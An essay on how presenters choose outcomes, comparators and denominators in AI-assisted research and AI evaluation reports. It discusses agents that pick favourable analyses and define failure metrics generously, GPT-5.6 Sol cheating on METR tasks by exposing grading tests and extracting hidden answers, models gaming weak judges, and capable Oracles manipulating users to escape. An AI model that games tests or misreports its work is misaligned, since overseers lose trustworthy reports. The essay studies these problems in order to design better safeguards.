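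A correction that covers every test can also erase real effects. Gunsilius and colleagues looked at 49 simulated datasets with a moderate effect for which Sol had reported the same analysis. Sol corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and applied no correction in the other nine. Its reports kept 30 of the 49 effects. A correction based on how much Sol's choice of analysis depended on the data would have kept 39.

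### Recording the model, prompt and pilot runs

One remedy is to extend the preregistration form to cover the agent. Vaccaro's template, from *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), fixes the model, prompt, settings and rules for excluding outputs, and records the history of pilot runs. Each of these choices can change the result, but a form written for human studies might have no place for some of them.

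The prompt can greatly change a language model's results even when the data stay the same. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) asked language models to decide whether 100 scientific peer reviews were written by a person or by AI. They treated all the reviews as human work because the reviews date from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. Depending on the prompt and settings, GPT-5.1 attributed between 0% and 8% of the reviews to AI. A researcher who wanted to report that AI was writing peer reviews could have picked the prompt and settings that gave 8%.

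Vaccaro's template would stop the researcher from switching prompts after registration. To prevent her from trying them all beforehand, it relies on the pilot history, which she may be the only person to know. A drug company can't secretly run its trial on the same patients before registering it, but anyone with access to a released model can run the whole experiment, delete the output and register the version that worked. The template therefore assumes that the researcher reports her pilot runs honestly. It also lets her choose a favourable prompt, provided she discloses how she arrived at it.

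### Registering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues propose a way to prevent this rehearsal. The researcher develops her method on current models, then registers the prompt, settings, analysis and a list of eligible model families. She runs the study on the first eligible model released afterwards. She can't have tuned her prompt to that model because it wasn't available when she registered.

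The list of eligible models has to be exact, or the researcher could wait for several releases and decide later which one qualified. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the families and setting measurable requirements, such as a maximum price or a minimum test score. The registration should also specify what counts as an invalid answer, and how many would disqualify a model and send her to the next one.

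Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks, using 20 models from four companies and 11 combinations of prompt and settings. In one task, a model judged whether peer reviews were written by AI. In the other, a model read what people had eaten on two consecutive days and decided which day had fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days to change anyone's diet, so the second day should have had fewer calories about half the time. They called a result hacked if a model attributed at least 3% of reviews to AI, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

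| Task | Hacked results | No longer hacked on the next model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% |

They also followed their own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Of the seven combinations that had produced a hacked result on the previous model, six failed to do so on Grok.

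These percentages need care because most hacked results in this study were not statistically significant. In the diary task, a model needed to choose the second day 59% of the time to reach p < 0.05, and only two of the 44 hacked results were that high. Many of the others may have been chance. By a count from the paper's table, 24% of all usable combinations in the diary task reached the 53% threshold. Combinations that had reached it on one model did so on the next only slightly more often, 27% of the time. The signs that some prompts worked on several models are clearer in the peer reviews, where 12% of all combinations reached the threshold, but 26% of those that had reached it once did so again.

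It doesn't much matter to the reader whether the first result came from luck or tuning, since testing on the next model exposes either. A strategic researcher can improve her chances somewhat by registering the prompt with the strongest result on the current model, or the one that has worked on the most models so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacked results in these cases, and at least 50% when she considered only one company's models, although some of those samples were very small. It also detected real effects about as often as repeating the measurement on the same model did.

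Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of only 10.3 days for a new model. Waiting without registering would not help, because four of the six models released after the registration still produced a hacked result with at least one of the 11 combinations. A researcher could still register many prompts privately and publish only the one that worked, but Thomas and colleagues reply that some registries block near-duplicate plans or eventually make every plan public.

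A more basic limit is that the protocol works only when the language model produces the data, such as by labelling reviews, because a new model then produces new data. Thomas and colleagues also recommend it for AI systems that do research on their own, but many of those systems analyse existing data. In the simulated employment trial, the chance differences were in the participants' records. An agent could search those records, register its best regression and wait for a new model, which would run the same code and get the same p-value.

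If the data already exist, the researcher could hide half the participants' data from the agent, let it explore the other half, and test its chosen analysis once on the hidden half. Gunsilius and colleagues accept that splitting the data could solve the selection problem, but object that it restricts what the agent can do. It also leaves fewer participants for the final test.

### Replaying the agent

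Rubin objected to flexible plans because readers can't know what the investigators would have done with a different sample. When the analyst is an AI agent, readers can find out by rerunning it on another sample. Gunsilius and colleagues use these reruns to correct a p-value after the agent has finished, even if nobody registered a plan.

Their method has four steps:

1. Run the agent once on all the data, and keep the analysis it chose, its code and its p-value.
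2. Draw many random subsamples of the data and run that code on each. Sort the subsamples into those with a p-value at least as small as the original and those with a larger one.
3. Restart the agent with the original prompt on subsamples from both groups, and record how often it chooses the same analysis.
4. Use the two frequencies to calculate the *selection multiplier*, and multiply the original p-value by it.

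If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, its choice doesn't depend on the result and the p-value can stand. If it chooses the analysis mainly when the result is favourable, the p-value is too small. In symbols,

corrected *p* = *p* × λ(*p*),

where λ(*p*) is the probability that the agent chooses this analysis when its p-value is *p* or lower, divided by the probability that it chooses it at all. Both probabilities assume that there is no real effect.

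The formula follows from the definition of a p-value. When there is no effect, a valid test gives a p-value of 0.03 or lower 3% of the time. But readers see the result only when the agent chose that test. If the agent is twice as likely to choose it when the p-value is that low, about 6% of the results readers see will have one.

#### A worked example

Gunsilius and colleagues asked the AI agent Luna to find the most compelling result on immigration and support for welfare, for a briefing by a think tank that favours immigration. Luna tried six outcomes and chose the one with the "clearest negative estimate", which had a p-value of 0.0123. The researchers then restarted the agent on 500 subsamples with p-values that small or smaller and 500 with larger ones. Luna chose the same analysis 79 times in the first group (15.8%) and 32 times in the second (6.4%).

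If there were no effect, 1.23% of datasets would belong to the first group and 98.77% to the second. The overall chance of choosing the analysis is therefore 0.0123 × 15.8% + 0.9877 × 6.4%, or about 6.5%. The multiplier is 15.8 / 6.5, or 2.42 using unrounded figures. The corrected p-value is 0.0123 × 2.42, or about 0.03, so the result remains significant.

If the original p-value had been 0.03, the same multiplier would have raised it to about 0.073 (0.03 × 2.42), and the result would no longer have been significant. This is only an illustration, because the multiplier depends on the p-value. A researcher with p = 0.03 would have to sort the subsamples at 0.03 and estimate a new multiplier.

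An agent that reports an analysis only when it is significant at the 5% level has a multiplier of 20, because it chooses that analysis in only one-twentieth of datasets without an effect. Applying this multiplier to the completers' result in the invented trial gives the same corrected p-value as before, about 0.65. The earlier calculation relied on researchers admitting that they would have reported the result only if it was significant, whereas replay estimates how selectively the agent reports from its behaviour. In the simulated employment trials, Luna's median multiplier was 19 where it could be estimated.

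#### How well does replay work?

The correction cut Luna's rate of false findings in the simulated trials from 98% to 5.1% with 640 replays per result, and to 2.0% with 240. Gunsilius and colleagues also used 240 replays on simulated trials in which the programme did increase employment.

| True effect on employment after 12 months | Test of employment named in advance | Agent's own p-value | After replay |
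|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5%, by design | 98% | 2.0% |
| 6.2 percentage points | 78.8% | 100% | 49.5% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99.0% | 100% | 87.9% |

The figures are the share of trials with a significant result. Naming the outcome in advance detects the smaller effect much more often than letting the agent search and correcting for the search afterwards. The comparison favours the plan because its author happened to name an outcome that the programme affected. If she had named psychological distress, which it did not affect, she would have missed the benefit. Replay is therefore most useful when a researcher doesn't know which outcome to test; otherwise she would learn more from a registered test, which she would need to run only once.

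Replay also depends on several assumptions. The agent has to choose the same analysis in enough replays to measure how often it does so. In 19 of 99 simulated trials it never did, and Gunsilius and colleagues treated those results as not significant. They warn that a very open prompt such as "find me something interesting" makes this failure more likely. The way the agent's choice depends on the results also has to be similar in a small subsample and in the full data, which more replays can't guarantee. The data must consist of independent units, such as people or restaurants, so the method doesn't yet cover time series. The agent also has to describe its analysis truthfully and recognise when two analyses are the same, though a stronger model can check this.

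When a presenter is self-interested, the most important assumption is that she chose the prompt without looking at the results and did not change it afterwards. Suppose she tries ten prompts, keeps the one that produces the best finding and replays only that one. The multiplier would measure how the agent selected its analysis but not how she selected the prompt. Registering the prompt would prevent her from selecting it by its results, unless she had already tried it on the same data.

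Replay also corrects a single p-value and leaves the wording of the conclusion to the agent. An agent that gets a corrected value of 0.073 can still call the result promising. Claude Code changed most of its verdicts even though its estimates changed little. So the researcher would still need a decision rule that the agent did not write.

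## What do reporting templates for AI evaluations leave open?

Companies that release AI models usually publish a *model report* (also called a system card) with the model's results on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The company is the presenter, and it often designs and runs the tests too. Like a drug trial's sponsor, it chooses the outcome (the score and the rule for awarding points), the comparator (which may be an older model, a rival or a group of human experts) and the denominator (the number of tasks or attempts). It also chooses the *harness*, the software and settings through which it runs the model on a test.

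An AI company wants a high score on a coding benchmark, because customers will pay for a model that programs well. A low score is more convenient on a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, since a high one may mean extra safeguards or a delayed release. A template therefore has to account for misleadingly low scores as well as misleadingly high ones.

### STREAM

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting benchmark tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Like CONSORT, which they cite as a precedent, STREAM covers the quality of the report and not the quality of the test.

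The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and a three-page template for developers to fill in. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test. These bear most directly on presenter discretion:

| Choice | What developers report under STREAM |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The type of question, the scoring method, and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability |
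| Comparator | Human scores and who the people were, or another comparison and the reason for not using people |
| Denominator | The number of questions, and how many times the model took the test |
| Harness | The exact model version, which safeguards were active, and how the testers prompted the model |
| Conclusion | What evidence would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer preregistered it |

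The item on safeguards covers misleadingly low scores. A model that refuses to answer questions about pathogens will do badly on a virology test, but may do much better once somebody bypasses the refusals.

Developers can fill in nearly all of this after they know the scores. Only the last row mentions preregistration, and a developer who preregistered nothing can satisfy that part by writing "no". STREAM therefore makes choices visible without fixing any of them beforehand. Developers may also leave out details that could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show these details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

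### Three model reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard that all three researchers had helped to write. The companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison describes what they did unprompted rather than whether they complied with it.

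Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. The reporting on individual tests was worse than these totals suggest. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for their time, so the average report was probably worse.

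One of OpenAI's tests shows that a testing choice can mislead readers even when the developer discloses it. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped to develop, asks models to find the fault in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used an early version with one correct answer per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. This suggests that o3 knew no more practical virology than o1. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, which requires picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed and colleagues think the easier format may have reached its ceiling.

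There is no sign that OpenAI chose the easier format to hide the improvement. It named the format in its report, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation of the harder one. But a reader who didn't know another format existed could not have guessed what difference it would make.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that it was better than its predecessors but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts. The model did better than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Reed and colleagues point out that even this comparison is not quite fair, because the experts had taken a harder format of the virology test than the model did.

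The seven unmet criteria included a sample question, full details of how the testers got answers from the model, and the evidence that would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic, for example, reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required factual knowledge or planning.

### Gaps in the public record

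Reed and colleagues read three reports closely. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026) built a system that automatically gathers test results from leaderboards, testing software and other contributors. The system combines these results with descriptions of each benchmark and marks what is missing. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

The system also identifies the test behind a headline score. In one example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% "on MATH" was about the advanced part of MATH-500, a smaller test from the same family. A reader who saw only "MATH" would have thought the score covered a larger set of questions.

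Ghosh and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. Most lacked the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the limit on answer length. They also looked at 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers had supplied none.

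Some of the missing settings may be in papers the system did not read. Unread papers are less likely to explain why only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of all such pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. The presenter's choice of settings is one possible reason. Ghosh and colleagues used the same threshold for every test and made no allowance for chance, so some of these differences may be noise.

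Documentation for half of the benchmarks also contained less than about 11% of the expected information. The field for a preregistration link was always empty. Some tests may still have been preregistered, because Ghosh and colleagues designed the system to collect what appears in published results and mostly left decisions made before a test to registries. The system therefore can't fix an outcome, comparator or denominator in advance. It shows readers which of these a presenter failed to explain, and is designed not to give grades.

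### Rules about the evaluator

Another approach is to regulate who does the testing. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has a standard called AEF-1. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists the December 2025 version, by Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues, under its full title, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*.

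SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, describes how it complies. It asks for a version of the model without safety filters and discloses which versions it received. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. A developer may mark confidential information for removal but can't remove a bad result. SecureBio's reports also state which tests it ran, with which tools and settings.

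These rules restrict the developer more than the evaluator. None of the practices SecureBio lists under AEF-1 commits SecureBio to an outcome, comparator or denominator before testing. An independent evaluator has less reason to favour a particular result, but it can still choose among several results after seeing them, so readers have to trust that it chose well.

Most of the evaluation reports examined for *Audit Cards* (2025) omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and type of access. The paper proposes a disclosure form that covers the evaluator's identity, its access to the model and any outside review. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), adds that evaluators should state the risk they are testing and the context in which the model would be used, so that readers can judge whether the design, measures and data suit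 that purpose. But evaluators who write down the purpose only after seeing the results can choose one that fits those results.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models has a Model Documentation Form. Companies that sign the code use it to describe a model's design, training data, computing power and energy use. The form mainly covers how they built the model, so it does little to limit which test results they report.

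Makers of the most powerful models must send the EU's AI Office a separate safety report with their test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random sampling stops a company from showing only the most reassuring answers. The code also requires these companies to set criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, which comes closer to a decision rule. But each company writes its own criteria and has considerable freedom to choose its tests.

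### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

A benchmark can fix more choices than a reporting standard does. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, chose the games and the scoring, and tested about 500 members of the public before the launch to find out how many moves people need. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who finished it. This excludes people who gave up, much as the 55% headline excluded patients who stopped their treatment. In ARC-AGI-3, the exclusion probably makes the baseline harder for a model to beat.

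Even with the outcome, comparator and denominator settled, the harness made a very large difference to the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives scores for the same model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features, designed by OpenAI for its own models, that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

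| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores in their columns, but they come from different effort settings. The gap between the columns is 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Choosing the best of six settings added only a point or two to the Provider Adapter score, so nearly all of the advantage came from the harness.

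Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on the same terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the tools its maker built for it. A customer who will use those tools may care more about the Provider Adapter score.

The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement gives a score of 99.9% without naming the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared this score with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. A fair comparison, with both models in the Standard harness, is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

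Sol would probably have done much better in the other harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that preserving reasoning and condensing conversations helped Sol solve all six levels of a game. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past that game's first level.

ARC Prize now plans to publish labeled results from both harnesses. CONSORT takes the same approach to absolute and relative effects. In both cases, a press release or news story can still quote one figure without the other.

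### Counting attempts to cheat

METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned earlier, is an estimate of the model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the result under two other rules:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
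| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

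Counting every cheating attempt as a failure can make a model look too weak, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the attempts changes the denominator, and it removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. This is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

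A rule fixed beforehand would have prevented the larger numbers from being the main result, but it would not have made the 11.3-hour figure reliable, because that figure depends on how much of the cheating METR detected. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. METR does not call any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

Because the planned measure had failed, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. From these it concluded that Sol's software and research skills were not far beyond those of other leading models. This may well be right, but the conclusion is based partly on figures from the company whose model METR was judging.

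OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review was meant to check for confidential information and changed no conclusions. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Missing tasks and unpublished versions

The effect of changing the denominator is easier to calculate. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real software problem. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a score of 74.9%, or about 357 tasks solved out of 477. OpenAI left out the other 23 tasks because it had not validated them on its own systems. GPT-5's score on the full benchmark would have been about 71% if it had failed all 23 and about 76% if it had solved them all.

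That same week, Anthropic reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500 tasks. Which company had the better score therefore depends on the 23 missing tasks. OpenAI disclosed how many tasks it left out, and leaving tasks out for a technical reason doesn't necessarily favour the model, so 74.9% may be a fair estimate. But a reader comparing the two percentages in a chart would not have known that they were based on different numbers of tasks. A benchmark's rules could settle this beforehand by counting any task a company doesn't run as a failure.

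Selection among versions of a model is harder to see. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that some companies could test several private versions on Chatbot Arena and publish the result for only one. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each one's score varies independently by chance. The highest-scoring version will on average score about two standard errors above its true level, or about 20 points if the standard error is 10 points. Testing that version again on fresh votes would remove this bias.

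McCaslin and colleagues cite this research and suggest that similar problems could arise in safety tests. In a biological test, a company would have a reason to publish its lowest score instead of its highest. STREAM requires companies to report the exact model version behind a result, but if a company reports only the version it chose, readers can't tell how many others there were.

### Registering a test before running it

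To know that count, readers would need a record the company made before testing. Reed and colleagues propose a nonbinding version of such a record for dangerous capabilities. Before testing a model, a developer would publish which results would indicate a substantially higher risk than it expects. It could change its interpretation as it learned more.

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic has published a threshold for each test, but neither company explained in its report how it would combine the results into a verdict. If a model passed the threshold on two tests and missed it on four, the company could then decide which tests mattered.

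A non-binding list of warning signs still leaves the verdict to the company. But if the company had named two tests as warning signs and the model had then crossed both thresholds, readers could ask why the verdict had not changed. The argument for keeping the list non-binding is that nobody yet knows how much weight each test deserves. If a strict rule relied on a poor test, the company could end up delaying a harmless model or approving a dangerous one.

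A company that publishes a plan can also still run the test privately first. Some researchers try to avoid this problem by registering their plans for the next model. Another solution is to keep some test questions secret. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely to itself and checks whether models do worse on them than on the tasks it has shared.

In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology went further with a new programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. The agency supplies the data, the measures and the scoring (NIST, 2026). According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026), every entrant gets the same data and measures, and the results will be public.

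This stops the presenter from choosing the outcome and the denominator, and gives every model the same comparators. Developers still decide whether to enter, so one that expects a poor result can stay out. The programme is also narrow so far, because its first three tasks, announced by NIST, all involve image analysis.

### Tests that go stale

The main objection to fixing a test early is that models improve faster than tests do. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as a more reliable selection from an older benchmark. In February 2026 it published an audit and stopped treating the benchmark as a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI had examined 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the problems during training.

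A company that had registered SWE-bench Verified as its main outcome for 2026 would have had to report a number it no longer believed, like the economists whose savings measure failed when participants withdrew their money. Similarly, if OpenAI had registered the easier format of the virology test, it would still have found no difference between o3 and o1.

Government institutes have not settled how flexible report templates should be. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists this among the open questions from an international discussion, because evaluators run many different kinds of tests.

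The objection is strong against fixing a test for years, but weaker against fixing it for one model. A developer could register the benchmark version, the harness and the denominator a few weeks before testing, and choose differently for its next model. It could also report the result of any late change beside the original result. If it found faulty tasks, for example, it would add a second score on the corrected benchmark, and readers could see how much of the improvement came from the correction.

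Somebody also has to decide when to retire a test. A company that is free to drop a benchmark at any time can do so for a good reason, such as a high rate of faulty tasks, or because a rival has overtaken the company's score. Benchmark authors could limit this choice by announcing in advance what rate of faulty tasks or what top score would lead them to retire a test, and by asking companies to report results on both the old and new tests for the first model after the change.

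## What could an AI system still choose if it had to report through a template?

AI agents also report on their own work, often to people who have too little time to check it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working about six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so they have to rely on summaries. An agent that writes its own summary is a presenter that can choose among many true figures.

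A fixed form narrows that choice by specifying the outcome, comparator and denominator, so the agent can't report only the work that went well or pick a weak predecessor to compare itself with. Every report has the same rows, so a supervisor can compare months or agents, and software can check thousands of reports. If the agent leaves a row empty, the supervisor can see the gap and assume the worst about the missing result, like the reader in Kasy and Spiess's model.

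A form also limits persuasive wording. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an AI system programmed to give the answer most likely to come true may, if it can choose its wording, phrase a prediction in a way that makes it self-fulfilling. A field that accepts only a number leaves the system much less room to do this.

### An invented form for failed tasks

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its software. Each month the agent fills in a form with how many tasks it attempted, how many it failed, the failures per 1,000 tasks attempted, the same rate for the previous agent, and any comments. One month, staff send 1,000 requests. If the agent attempts them all, it completes 920, partly completes 50 and gets 30 wrong. Each request has five steps, and each of the 80 unsuccessful requests goes wrong at one step.

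| What the agent does | Failed | Attempted | Failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts requests, with partial work as failure | 80 | 1,000 | 80 |
| Counts requests, with partial work as success | 30 | 1,000 | 30 |
| Counts steps | 80 | 5,000 | 16 |
| Declines the 100 hardest requests, which would have produced 50 of the failures | 30 | 900 | 33 |
| Invents 1,000 trivial extra tasks and completes them all | 80 | 2,000 | 40 |

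In the first three rows, the agent describes the same work in different words. In the last two, it uses the strict definitions from the top row but changes what it does. A supervisor who applied those definitions to the agent's records would correct the second and third rows to 80, but would confirm the 33 in the fourth row, because the agent failed only 30 of the 900 requests it attempted. The form has no row for the 100 hardest jobs, which staff had to do themselves.

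The company could count declined requests as failures, which would raise the rate in the fourth row to 130 per 1,000. But the agent would then score better by attempting everything, including requests it should refuse because they are impossible or unsafe.

The comparator can similarly mislead if the two rates count different things. Suppose the previous agent counted requests and reported 60 failures per 1,000. If the new agent counts steps, the form could show an improvement from 60 to 16 even though the new agent failed more often.

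The comments box gives the agent most of the freedom it would have in an ordinary summary. It could truthfully write that many of the unfinished requests were unclear, and leave the reader thinking that staff were to blame. But without the box, the agent would have nowhere to report that one of its 30 failures had deleted a customer's records, because the form counts that as one failure, the same as a misspelt menu.

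If the company asked the agent to help draft the form, the agent could have suggested counting steps. It could reasonably argue that steps vary less in size than requests do. The correct entry would then be 16, and an auditor checking the entry against the form's definitions would find nothing wrong. Official forms can contain distorting definitions too, as the trans fat label does, but the companies that fill in that form didn't write it.

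All of this can happen without an agent intending to deceive anyone. Developers who train agents to achieve low failure rates, or keep the agents that report the lowest rates, favour any behaviour that lowers the rate, whether or not it improves the work.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The general worry comes from writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* considers a system that searches for the option that scores best by some criterion. If its designers forbid that option, the next best may be the most similar one that the ban doesn't cover.

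In this example, an AI system has the goal of making people happy. It behaves well until it becomes capable enough to think of giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for heroin, so it considers cocaine instead. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it considers inventing a new one. When they also ban forcing drugs on people, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

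The system's preferences in round *i* are *U_i*, and the best option it can find is *X_i*, which the programmers dislike. They add a penalty *P_i*, giving new preferences *U_(i+1)* = *U_i* + *P_i*, and for a while the system's behaviour seems acceptable. Once it can consider more options, it chooses *X_(i+1)*, which differs from *X_i* just enough to avoid the penalty.

Arbital gives three conditions under which to expect this:

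- The system is searching for anything that meets its criterion.
- There are too many similar options for the designers to list.
- The designers can't state exactly what they value.

Noughts and crosses fails the second condition because anyone can check all nine squares. Chess is complicated, but it fails the third condition for a computer program because its rules define winning exactly. The layout of the invented form is as easy to check as noughts and crosses because it has only five boxes. But "task" and "failure" refer to software maintenance, which varies endlessly and has no rules that define success exactly.

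Arbital recommends listing what a system may do instead of what it may not. This supports templates, because a template is a list of permitted statements, while a supervisor who only banned misleading statements would have to keep adding to the ban. The permitted categories still have to be narrow, since a category like "Failures per 1,000 attempted" permits all five rows of the table.

This argument rests on the logic of search and an analogy to people who obey the letter of a law but evade its purpose. It doesn't establish how often AI systems behave this way. One commenter on the page objects that sensible designers won't build a system to maximise an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions, because that design looks hopeless from the start. The reply is that advanced systems will probably end up maximising something over a wide range of options anyway. With the invented form, an agent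 is under pressure to find a convenient definition only if it gains something from a low number.

### Restricting an AI system to a short list of answers

An older proposal restricts the system more than a form does, leaving it almost nothing to phrase. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, discuss an *Oracle*, an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume that it is extremely capable and would manipulate its users into releasing it if it could. Their *low-bandwidth Oracle* must choose its answer from a fixed list that people believe to be safe. In the extreme case the list is "yes" and "no", and the Oracle is unlikely to persuade anyone of anything with either word.

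A template limits how much information the system can report. A choice among *m* answers conveys at most log₂ *m* bits, so a yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit, a choice from a list of 32 at most five, and a count of failures in 1,000 requests at most about ten. A 300-word comment takes up roughly 14,400 bits as ordinary computer text. Much of that is redundant, but the comment can describe the deleted customer records, which a failure count would leave out.

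Several short answers may also be dangerous together even when each is safe alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine people who trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. If they ask two Oracles for five bits each, each could supply half of a harmful ten-bit message. The remedy is to verify and reward the first answer before asking for the second. Each Oracle must also optimize only for the reward for its next answer, or it could spread a harmful message over many questions.

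An AI system that has to report through a short list can't argue its case, but it can still define terms generously. If it were asked whether it finished a request, it would have to decide whether partial work counts as "yes". A bare "yes" could be worse than a sentence, because the sentence might reveal which part was missing.

### Confessions

A different approach is to stop rewarding concealment, so that the system has less reason to look for a gap in the form. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), published that December, describes an experiment of this kind. A *confession* is a second output, separate from the model's answer to the user, that covers three things:

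1. All the instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have met, including implicit ones.
2. Whether the answer met each of them.
3. Any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

During training, a separate model scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the analysis is accurate and the uncertainties are covered. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats on a task and admits it is rewarded for the admission and keeps any reward it got by cheating. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes four of the OpenAI researchers comparing the arrangement to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. They hypothesize that such training will produce maximally honest confessions.

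In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the sentence lengths did not match these labels. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then didn't confess was 4.4%. That is a share of all the test answers, not just those that broke an instruction. If the model had broken instructions in half of its answers, it would have concealed 8.8% of the violations, and if it had done so in a fifth, 22%. OpenAI's chart separates the four combinations of compliance and confession, which is more informative than the average.

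In another test, a weak model judged both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the judge, so its answers scored higher even as a stronger evaluator found them getting worse. Meanwhile, its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations. This is encouraging because admitting a trick was apparently easier than inventing a false account that would satisfy the judge.

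OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept. Confessions reveal misbehaviour but don't prevent it, they aren't always accurate, and the training used relatively little computation and data. When a confession missed a violation, it was usually because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake.

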